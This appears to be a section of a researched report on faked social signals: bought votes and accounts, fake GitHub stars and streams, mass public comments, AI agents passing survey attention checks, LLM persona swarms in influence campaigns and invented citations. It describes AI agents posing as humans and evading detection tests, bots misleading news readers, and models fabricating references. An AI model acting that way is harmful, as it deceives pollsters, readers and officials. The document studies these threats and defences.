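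Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar test on Reddit itself with 93,019 posts and about 96,000 comments. They randomly gave each one an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote within an hour of its appearance, and checked its score four days later. One up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and its chance of reaching 2,000 points by about a quarter. Up-votes did not significantly raise the average score of comments. Down-votes had a lasting effect this time, lowering the scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%.

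Reddit's ranking probably explains why down-votes hurt there but not on the other site. Reddit moves a down-voted comment below its neighbors and by default shows only the top 200, so readers who would have up-voted it may never see it. If this explanation is right, the fake criticism that worried product reviewers should also worry forum users, at least where a low score hides a comment before sympathetic readers arrive.

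People may have become more cynical about such signals since 2013. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, selected 2,442 Reddit posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users between April 2025 and January 2026. They gave about eight in nine of them a visible award worth $1 and left the rest as a comparison group. The awards came from either an account that looked like an ordinary person's or an obvious bot. The message with each award praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery.

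None of the awards made recipients post more over the next 12 hours. Recipients of lottery awards from the bot posted somewhat less than the comparison group. When an apparent human praised someone's morals, that person's later posts got more votes, but this effect disappears after correction for the number of comparisons. An earlier Reddit experiment found that awards increased effort. It used anonymous awards and larger groups, and ran before Reddit overhauled its award system in 2023, any of which could explain the different result.

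Oda and colleagues suggest that low-effort approval such as likes and up-votes may be losing its effect as trust online declines. Their experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it measured what recipients did after getting an award. The experiments with random votes measured how other readers judged the posts that received them. An award may have little effect on its recipient but still influence those readers.

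### What accounts and engagement cost

A faker needs many accounts to produce more than a few votes. Most platforms ask new users for a phone number and text a code to it. Businesses known as SIM farms, which own thousands of SIM cards, receive these codes for customers and charge for each verification. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

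In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID.

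Strict rules in one country help only if readers can see where an account comes from. On Facebook, an account registered cheaply abroad can comment on Japanese politics, and few readers will notice that it is foreign. On WhatsApp and Telegram, the phone number shows the country, so an operator has to buy a local one. Verifications for these apps are much more expensive, averaging $1.02 for WhatsApp and 89 cents for Telegram. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, while prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no link with elections. The researchers interpret the rise as demand from influence campaigns, though they did not observe the buyers.

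Providers also vary in quality. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from whether the provider used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognize.

A new account looks suspicious, so sellers also offer older ones. Surfshark (2026), a company that sells privacy software, notes that prices rise with an account's age and number of followers. Some sellers also offer accounts that have already passed an identity check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts that lists "real-name" accounts and accounts with a thousand followers as separate products. *SecuritySnack* also found trusted Google advertising accounts on sale for between £5 and €300.

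Most customers want likes rather than accounts, and other businesses sell likes directly. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, has tested this market since 2019 by buying engagement for its own harmless posts and watching what the platforms do. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers spent €252 on engagement across seven platforms. In return, 30,011 fake accounts supplied 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, at an average price of about a quarter of a cent each. At the cheapest rate on X, €10 would have bought 156,000 views.

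| Platform | Phone verification, world average | Ready-made account | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought engagement still up after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 (listed as Meta) | €0.086 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | $0.10 | €0.008 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | $0.11 | €0.072 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| X | $0.10 | €0.013 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | – | €0.067 | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte | – | €0.715 | 96% | 70% |
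| Bluesky | – | €0.116 | 55% | 100% |

The verification prices come from the University of Cambridge and the other columns from Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, who give two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. A finished Instagram or X account can cost less than an average verification, presumably because sellers verify accounts in the cheapest countries and sell off poor ones in bulk.

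Platforms deleted an average of 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. But deleting an account does not necessarily delete its votes. Readers still saw inflated counts on VKontakte, a Russian social network that removed nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and on Bluesky, which removed more than half the accounts without lowering the counts at all.

About three quarters of the order arrived within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. Where a site ranks posts by early votes, an inflated count has probably already raised a post's ranking by the time the count falls four weeks later, much as Amazon deleted paid reviews after sellers had made their extra sales. Slower delivery may therefore turn out to be more useful against manipulation than the deletions.

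The market involves a large number of clicks but little revenue. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced some of the payments and found that one provider, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 at a single cryptocurrency address in 26 months. At the prices in the experiment, that would buy about 90 million likes, views, shares and comments. The provider probably has other addresses.

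AI contributed little to any of these clicks. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did use GPT-4o to write the posts and other models to make the images and videos, and after the initial setup their system published to every platform in the test without human help. For €10, it could have produced thousands of images. But when they bought the same engagement for AI-made and handmade posts, neither kind got it consistently faster. Of the types of engagement they bought, AI can improve comments most because they contain text. Cyabra, a company that worked on the report, found newer fake accounts using AI to join real conversations instead of repeating slogans to one another.

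### Stars and streams

The same market also sells fake counts where a count has direct commercial value, such as on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users can give a project a star, and other programmers treat a high number of stars as a sign that the code is useful and safe. For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except give a star, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time.

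Fake stars increased sharply in 2024. Most promoted short-lived projects that contained malicious software, often disguised as pirated programs or game cheats, so people who trusted the count could infect their computers. Among ordinary projects, fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months and afterward seemed to hurt the projects. This fits what happened to Amazon sellers after they stopped buying reviews, and it suggests that programmers eventually judge a project by using it. The accounts behaved simply enough that ordinary scripts could have run them. AI appears in the study mostly as a product being promoted, since AI tools were among the most common legitimate-looking projects with fake stars.

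AI made a real difference in music streaming fraud. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician, Michael Smith, with using bots to play songs billions of times and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, Smith ran about a thousand bot accounts in 2017 and calculated that they could produce 661,440 streams a day. Running the bots did not require AI, and this sort of fraud is much older than music generators.

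If all the streams went to one unknown song, its 241 million plays a year would attract attention. Spread over 100,000 songs, the same streams come to fewer than seven plays per song per day. Nobody could record that many songs, but prosecutors say that Smith obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated ones. A platform that looks for suspiciously popular songs will miss this kind of fraud, which is detectable only from the accounts, because they play music all day and share an operator.

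### Comments to officials and letters to legislators

Governments count opinions too. US agencies must invite public comments on many proposed rules, and legislators' offices track what constituents write to them about. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had used software to file over 7.7 million comments for net neutrality under invented names, and a campaign paid for by the broadband industry accounted for another 8.5 million against it.

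Much of this text was repetitive, so analysts could find large groups of near-identical comments. Language models removed that clue. In 2019, Harvard student Max Weiss used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write comments on Idaho's application to change its Medicaid program, which is health insurance for people on low incomes. He submitted 1,001 of them to the federal website, where they made up 55% of all comments received. He then told the agency and asked it to withdraw them. In a separate test, people trying to tell the machine-written comments from human ones were right about half the time.

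In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to roughly 7,000 state legislators in the United States, some written by students and others by OpenAI's GPT-3. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI-written emails. This suggests that staff treated most of them as coming from constituents, although some offices answer everything, and a reply does not show that the email changed anyone's mind. GPT-3 was also far weaker than the models available now.

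US agencies are somewhat better protected than legislators against fake messages, because they are supposed to respond to the arguments in comments rather than count supporters. A thousand versions of one argument should therefore count once. Legislators reasonably want to know how many voters care about a bill, and anyone with a language model and a list of names can fake that number with varied letters. Phone calls and visits from constituents are harder to fake. A large number of distinct comments still takes up an agency's time, because somebody must read them to find out that they contain nothing new.

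### Survey answers

Opinion polls should be harder to fake than a comment box when pollsters choose whom to ask, but many polls now draw on online panels, whose members sign up and answer questionnaires for small payments. Cheats have used simple bots to fill in surveys for years. To catch them, researchers add attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that passes these checks. Westwood gave OpenAI's o4-mini a prompt of about 500 words and, for each survey, a made-up identity with an age, income, education and home state. The agent remembered its earlier answers, read at a plausible speed and made typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials on 20 kinds of attention check. Some questions were meant to catch AI by asking for something few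 humans can do, such as reciting the Constitution. The agent declined 97.7% of these requests.

The agent could also be instructed to bias its answers. When Westwood asked which country was America's main military rival, 86% of the agent's answers named China. When Westwood added an instruction not to portray China negatively, 12% did. The agent could favor one party in the same way while still reporting its assigned political affiliation, so a pollster who checked the balance of Democrats and Republicans would see nothing odd.

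A few fake answers can reverse a close poll. If a candidate leads a poll of *n* people by a share *m* of the sample, slightly more than *n* × *m* extra answers for the trailing candidate will reverse the lead. In a poll of 1,600 people with a lead of one percentage point, that is 17 answers. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Pushing the new lead beyond the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. Westwood notes that an attacker would have to get fake members onto a panel and then have the pollster select them. Polls that contact people by random phone number or postal address are probably immune.

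In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), the survey researchers Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue that this last difficulty is the main obstacle, because completing one questionnaire is far easier than staying on a panel, where companies track a member's devices, identity and behavior over many surveys. They also object that Westwood withheld the agent's code, so nobody else can check the results. PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the group works for Prolific, a large panel company, and another used to advise it. Their distinction is still sound, and Westwood did not test whether an agent could stay on a panel undetected.

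A study funded by Prolific used a detector the company had built to check responses from real survey panels. It found text that a human probably did not write in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* does not treat the result as uniform across the industry.

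 In that report, the detector also correctly identified all 125 surveys that AI had completed.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent estimate so far. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that most humans passed and many agents failed. The most effective test was based on typing, because agents tend to paste text or press keys at an unnaturally even pace. Others used instructions hidden in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific, which is statistically indistinguishable from the in-person rate, to 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

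Not all of those failures came from AI agents. A person at home may look up an answer or paste in text from a chatbot, which no one in the supervised in-person group did. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. The failures still affected the results. Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI to fill in surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer significant once Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test.

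Surveys that anyone can join through a public link lack a panel's protections. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an Australian survey from September 2025 for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. It received 32 in three weeks, then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. They noticed because the total was so far above what they expected. Thirty extra responses would have been much harder to spot and would still have made up nearly half the sample.

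Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert to build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. After repeated refinement, the agent was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. They conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive for anyone who wants to make money from surveys. That reasoning does not apply to someone who wants to change a poll. The 52 answers needed to change the most resistant of Westwood's seven polls would cost $324.

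The accounts would be harder to get. If a pollster draws 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000, an operator who wants 17 fakes in the sample needs about 1,000 accounts on the panel, or fewer if the fakes always answer and real members often don't. Each account needs an identity and a history that the panel company accepts.

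## AI personas that make an opinion look widely held

A fake survey panelist has to get past a company that checks devices and identities. In a comment thread, readers do most of the checking, and they see little more than a name, a picture and a few earlier posts. An operator whose personas convince those readers can make it look as if a group of people reached the same opinion separately, which bought likes can't do.

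### How one operator becomes a crowd

The operator starts with accounts, which are cheap on most platforms. Each account needs a persona, an invented person with a name, an age, a job and a way of talking. An LLM can write hundreds of personas and follow the right one whenever it posts. One might be a retired nurse in Ohio who leaves long, patient comments, and another a sarcastic student in Leeds who never uses capital letters.

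Personas also need a posting history. If an account has been chatting about football and recipes, a reader who opens its profile sees what looks like an ordinary person. Stored notes keep each persona consistent with its earlier posts and let it answer people who reply. Finally, the personas can disagree with one another, since real people who share a conclusion seldom share all their reasons. One persona might support a policy grudgingly, while another might support it for a reason the first rejects.

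This variety works because readers can't observe whether commenters are independent and have to infer it from the differences between them. Suppose twenty commenters oppose a new road, each in different words. Twenty unconnected residents would nearly always word their comments differently. One operator with twenty accounts could do the same, but when a person had to write every comment, many operators pasted the same text instead. If one operator in ten varied the wording (an invented figure), real residents were ten times as likely as a fake crowd to produce varied comments, and a reader who started at even odds could end up 91% sure that the residents were real. Once an LLM lets every operator vary the text with almost no effort, both sources are equally likely to produce varied comments, and the reader should stay at 50%.

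### The swarm hypothesis

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy article that *Science* published in January 2026, gives the best-known warning about such systems. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, and that coordinate toward shared goals while varying their tone and content. Under this definition, the agents also adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Older bot networks lacked most of these abilities. They gained visibility by repeating fixed messages on a schedule, which made them fairly easy to spot.

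Some of the argument is based on things that have already happened. LLMs have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies, and people have rated machine-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people. Deepfakes and fabricated news outlets have entered political debate. The article cites the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States as cases of AI-supported interference. Engineers have also built systems in which several LLM agents plan, remember and communicate, though mostly for other purposes.

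Schroeder and colleagues describe a possible future in which a single adversary runs thousands of personas, maps a social network to find receptive communities, and tests millions of small variations of a message to see which ones spread. The personas could stay in a community for years and gradually change how its members talk. They could also promote the same view in groups that rarely agree, so that left and right appear to share it. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and consider them more likely where platforms reward engagement and do little to show where content comes from.

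If people come to suspect that much of what they read is machine-written, Schroeder and colleagues expect both readers and ranking algorithms to fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Attention would then move to celebrities, politicians and big brands, and ordinary people would find it harder to be heard. Readers might also return to professional journalism and other outlets that answer for their mistakes. The researchers think that whether this would help or harm democracy depends on how open and varied those institutions are.

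The cues that readers fall back on are not equally reliable. Follower counts are already for sale, so a reader who turns to them is swapping one easily faked cue for another. An established newspaper's reputation took decades to build and would suffer if the paper printed a fabrication, so it is much closer to the kind of signal Spence described. Suspicion of bots also harms real critics, because anyone can dismiss them as fake. Some operators of AI personas may even welcome exposure because it makes real critics easier to dismiss.

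### Experiments with invented commenters

A comment thread can change minds without any AI. *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* (Dolan, 2019) describes an experiment by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues. They wrote two blog posts, one accepting that humans cause global warming and one rejecting it, and two threads of ten comments, each entirely on one side. They randomly assigned nearly 400 people to read one post with one thread.

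Readers were more likely to agree with a post when the comments supported it, whichever side it took. The comments also affected beliefs about climate change, mostly indirectly, by changing how much agreement readers thought there was. A direct effect appeared only among people who spent at least 100 seconds on the thread. The researchers made up the comments but presented them as an ordinary thread, so participants had no obvious reason to think they were fake. Both threads were unanimous, and Lewandowsky told Dolan that it was still unclear how many dissenters would eliminate the effect.

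In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether varying the wording of a repeated message adds to its effect. They took messages that many accounts had copied word for word in two real campaigns, one claiming that Democrats stole the 2020 US election and one promoting a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. They then used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase each message ten times. The paraphrases kept most of the meaning and used a 44% more varied vocabulary.

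The researchers showed 1,200 Americans a set of social media posts. For one group, seven in ten posts repeated a campaign message word for word. A second group saw AI paraphrases of it instead, and a control group saw neither. Participants then estimated how widely people agreed with the campaign's broad claim. In the results below, *b* is the estimated difference between two groups on that measure.

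| Comparison | Difference in perceived consensus (*b*) | 95% confidence interval | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI paraphrases against control | 1.727 | 0.246 to 3.208 | 0.022 |
| Verbatim copies against control | 1.200 | −0.281 to 2.680 | 0.112 |
| AI paraphrases against verbatim copies | 0.527 | −0.960 to 2.015 | 0.487 |

The last row directly compares paraphrasing with copying and shows no significant difference. The data are compatible with paraphrasing being noticeably better than copying, about equal, or slightly worse, so the first two rows don't prove that paraphrasing works and copying doesn't.

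Neither kind of repetition had a significant overall effect on belief in the exact claim, the broad story or a related claim. Most participants already disbelieved the claims, which may have limited any effect of repetition. In an unplanned analysis, paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats (*P* = 0.046), but this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

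Paraphrasing had its clearest advantage over verbatim copying in people's willingness to share. People who saw verbatim copies were less willing than the control group to share one of the posts, but people who saw paraphrases were not significantly less willing. Even on this measure, the direct difference between paraphrases and copies was not significant (*P* = 0.075).

Dash and colleagues found that software mostly couldn't recognize the paraphrases as AI-written, but they did not test whether people could. Participants did notice that somebody was trying to persuade them, and both repetition groups rated that intent above 5 on a scale that ended at 6. The group that saw paraphrases still perceived more agreement than the control group. Participants saw all the posts in one sitting, and the experiment varied only the wording, without the histories and temperaments that a full set of personas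 would have.

### Bots that argue with the news

Personas can also contradict true information. Lu, Lim and Yin (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, had 176 Americans judge whether political news stories that people found difficult were real or fake. Everyone saw three comments by earlier human participants. One group also saw three comments by GPT-4o bots that always argued for the wrong answer, and another also saw three bot replies to the human comments that did the same. The instructions told participants that they were reviewing the news with other workers from the recruitment site, implying that the bots were human too.

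Both kinds of bot reduced people's accuracy on individual stories by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Discernment, the difference between how often a person calls real news real and how often they call fake news real, fell by 0.61 standard deviations with bot comments and 0.73 with bot replies. Discernment is averaged over each person's judgments, which removes a lot of random variation, so these larger figures may reflect a similar underlying change.

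The bots mainly encouraged doubt. They made people less willing to share real news but had no significant effect on their willingness to share fake news. This drop was largest when the story went against the participant's politics.

Lu and colleagues tested no misleading comments written by people. Their results therefore show that a few contrary comments can mislead readers, but not that an LLM misleads them better than a paid human would. AI matters here because it can supply three such comments under every story on a site.

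### When people know, or suspect, that the voices are artificial

Labeling the personas as AI seems like an easy remedy. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people in the UK and US discussed questions in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents, and they appear to have known the agents were AI. For one group of participants, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. For another, one agent disagreed and two agreed. For the last group, the agents began with the same two-to-one split, but the two supporters switched sides one after the other until all three disagreed with the participant.

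On factual questions, opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with the participant from the start. This measure counts movement in either direction, and some people hardened their original view. With gradual conversion, confidence rose late and ended higher than in the group with a lone dissenter, perhaps because a growing majority feels like accumulating evidence. The agents had much less influence on questions of value, such as policy preferences.

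Participants' written comments help explain who resisted. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and held to their views. Some dismissed agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter more independent. Lee and Lee warn that designers could stage what they call "consensus theater". The comments suggest that a crowd with some disagreement would be more convincing than a unanimous one, so variety in temperament matters as well as in wording.

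AI agents can shape a group's habits even when nobody has told them to persuade anyone. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 played a 40-round game. In each round, every player described the same abstract shape to a random partner and earned more if the two descriptions matched. The researchers varied how many of the 24 were AI agents. They told participants that any partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs were in the group.

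With three agents in the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group. With eight agents they were 23% less alike, and with twelve they were 14.5% less alike. With eighteen, agreement recovered, but the group adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. It talked about triangles and squares, whereas groups led by humans had settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit". The agents all ran on the same model, so they described the shape in similar ways from the start, and they changed their descriptions less than people did.

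People were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI wrote it. In the group with eighteen agents, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed, although these participants were also less happy with the group's final description. But that group had only six humans, and each condition had only one group. Because members influence one another, chance events early in a game could explain some of the differences. The task, describing a shape, also had no political meaning. The experiment is better evidence of how influence could build up than of how many agents it takes.

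### A week on a private social network

These experiments removed most of what competes for attention on a real platform. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) came closer to normal conditions in *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns* by building their own social network. Their 311 American participants used it for at least half an hour a day over three days and answered surveys before and after. In two of the three conditions, the researchers secretly ran six accounts, which posted 100 standard talking points from either the left or the right. Each condition had at least 2,000 posts. The planted ones made up less than 5%, and participants wrote most of the rest. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that a few users might have a hidden agenda.

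The right-wing accounts moved participants' beliefs 1.32 points to the right on a 100-point scale, compared with the network that had no planted posts. The left-wing accounts had no detectable effect. People who saw the right-wing accounts also came to see themselves as about 2 points further left of the average American, which suggests they now thought the country was more right-wing.

People wrote these posts in advance, and the accounts never replied to anyone, so LLM personas that held conversations might have a larger effect. But each condition was one network in one week, so a single lively argument could have produced a difference of a point or two. Alister and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a person's change in belief and their change in perceived norms. This counts somewhat against the theory that fake crowds work by changing what people think others believe,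 though a real link would be hard to detect with shifts this small.

### The case against large effects

The best-studied influence campaign on social media seems to have changed very little. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran fake American accounts on Twitter. A 2023 analysis by Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content and found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. Eady's team also found that the posts mostly reached people who already identified strongly as Republicans, and that those people saw far more political content from politicians and news outlets than from the fake accounts.

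Open persuasion by well-funded campaigns often fails too. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman concluded from 49 field experiments that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. By election day most voters have a party, years of information and friends to talk to. A few dozen strangers in a comment section are unlikely to sway them if months of advertising did not.

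The laboratory results do not contradict this. Participants were paid to read the material and heard few other voices, and the researchers usually measured the effect within minutes. Dash and colleagues found no overall change in belief even under those conditions, which should make an effect easier to find. In the one study that let people behave naturally for several days, the effect was about one point in a hundred, and only for one side.

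An operator also has to get the posts seen. An LLM can write a million comments overnight, but a new account with no followers has almost no audience. If the main limit on operators in 2016 was how much attention their posts got, cheaper text does little to help them.

### Cost, persistence and norms

The skeptics' evidence from 2016 comes from a campaign that relied on human labor, and AI has since lowered labor costs in at least one real operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other sites almost word for word. Then its operators started using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them, which became obvious when the model's notes about its instructions appeared in published articles. Daily output rose to 2.4 times that of the site's busier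 period before the change, and the range of topics widened, though other things may have changed at the site at the same time. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

How much this matters depends on whether the effect is small or zero. Suppose it costs a cent to show a post to one person, and one in every 10,000 people who see it changes their mind. Each changed mind costs $100. If AI cuts the cost of showing the post to a tenth of a cent, each changed mind costs $10, so a campaign that was a waste of money can become worthwhile without getting any more persuasive. But if the posts change nobody's mind, the campaign is a waste of money at any price, and we can't tell from the studies of 2016 whether the effect is very small or zero.

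The effect of persistence is harder to judge, because none of these experiments lasted longer than a week. Dash and colleagues point out that repetition affects belief more when it is spread over time. Persistence may also matter because personas can supply new names indefinitely, and Connor Desai and colleagues found that only new names kept raising confidence. Long-running personas could also gather real followers, which would solve part of the attention problem. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them over months or years.

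According to the argument from norms, opinion surveys may measure the wrong effect. Someone who wrongly believes that most neighbors favor a policy may keep quiet about opposing it, but a pollster would still record that person as an opponent. Perceived agreement rose in the experiments by Lewandowsky and by Dash and colleagues, in the latter case without a general change in belief. The Internet Research Agency also aimed to disrupt trust, which a study of votes and opinions would not fully capture.

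On present evidence, the skeptics seem right about national elections. The case against them is stronger for subjects on which people have no settled view and few others are speaking. In an unplanned analysis, Dash and colleagues found that AI paraphrases raised perceived consensus more among people who knew less about the topic. Ten invented residents would go unnoticed in a presidential campaign, but they could easily form the majority in a town's online discussion of a planning application.

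### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Operators are now trying to build such systems. In August 2025, Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reported on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seemed to be using generative AI for influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to a podcast by Lawfare, a law and national security publication, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of its targets and generates resilient personas. Company documents can show what a system was meant to do but are weak evidence of how many people it influenced.

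In September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had given AI agents control of whole influence campaigns. Hundreds of agents running on Chinese open models created fake accounts by themselves, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). US officials called this one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. People with knowledge of the campaigns considered them crude, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the Times article.

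The investigation found that IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, ran about 1,000 AI-powered accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts the company bought had worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful at boosting engagement. He also said the project was defensive research and that IntelEye does not run influence campaigns, so the company had a motive to play down the results. Still, the number of accounts that failed suggests that keeping personas running is difficult.

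Other operations mix AI with older methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes an Iranian operation that combined planted articles with mass commenting. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reports that X identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, of which only about 200 were posting the anti-AI content that made the headline. The total number of accounts can therefore overstate how many joined a particular debate.

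These cases have several features of a swarm, but none clearly has all of them at scale. In October 2026, after the Times investigation, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Researchers could be missing the most effective swarms, since these would look like ordinary crowds. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in data from the 2024 US election, but these findings do not show how many readers were persuaded. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers the effect on public opinion unsettled, even though AI can increase the quantity and quality of propaganda.

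Even view counts, the basic measure of reach, have become unreliable. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates before the US midterm elections. Some of the posts were AI-made clips of actors and musicians attacking Democrats. A high count can impress voters, and it can also lead journalists or researchers to mistake the operation's bots for its audience.

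## Citations and reference lists as signs of reliability

Readers who distrust crowds of strangers can look for cited sources instead. They may infer from a citation that the source exists and supports the claim. If many papers cite it, they may also infer that scholars found it useful. Each inference can fail separately. A reference can name a paper nobody wrote, a real paper can be irrelevant to the sentence that cites it, and a paper can have hundreds of citations because its author bought them.

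Searching for a cited paper's title shows within seconds whether the paper exists, but readers have to read it to find out whether it supports the claim. Checking whether a citation count is genuine means looking through the citing papers, which almost nobody does.

### References to papers that do not exist

An LLM that doesn't look up a source writes a reference the way it writes anything else, by producing text that resembles its training data. It may combine a plausible title with the names of real specialists and a suitable journal, and so cite a paper that does not exist.

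In the broadest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which post research before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each cited title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Typing errors and obscure sources had always left some titles unmatched, so the researchers counted only the rise in unmatched titles above the level before LLMs. By August 2025, invented references made up an estimated 0.39% of all references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

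A second audit, which Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, found far fewer invented references in PubMed Central but also a steep rise. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), one paper in 2,828 contained invented references in 2023, and one in 458 did in 2025. In January and February 2026, the rate was one in 277.

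The rise in invented references is better established than their frequency, because the two audits' estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. Topaz's team found about 51 invented references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive works out at nearly 1,400. Topaz's team seems to have started from references that gave an identifier, such as a PubMed number, and may have missed many invented ones that gave none. Zhao and colleagues may have counted some real sources as invented because the databases had not yet listed them.

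Small errors in method can greatly distort estimates of how many references are invented when the true rate is low. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in 50 survey papers about LLMs were invented. Checking the papers' source files reduced the figure to 0.14%. Title searches can also miss fakes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a reference with a real title and the right venue but entirely the wrong authors, all prominent in the field. At the computing education conference where that study found the most invented references, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

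Consultants have made the same mistake in reports for governments and businesses. *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (張, 2026) describes a report for the Australian government in which Deloitte cited invented papers and an invented court judgment after using GPT-4o. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations correctly pointed to their sources.

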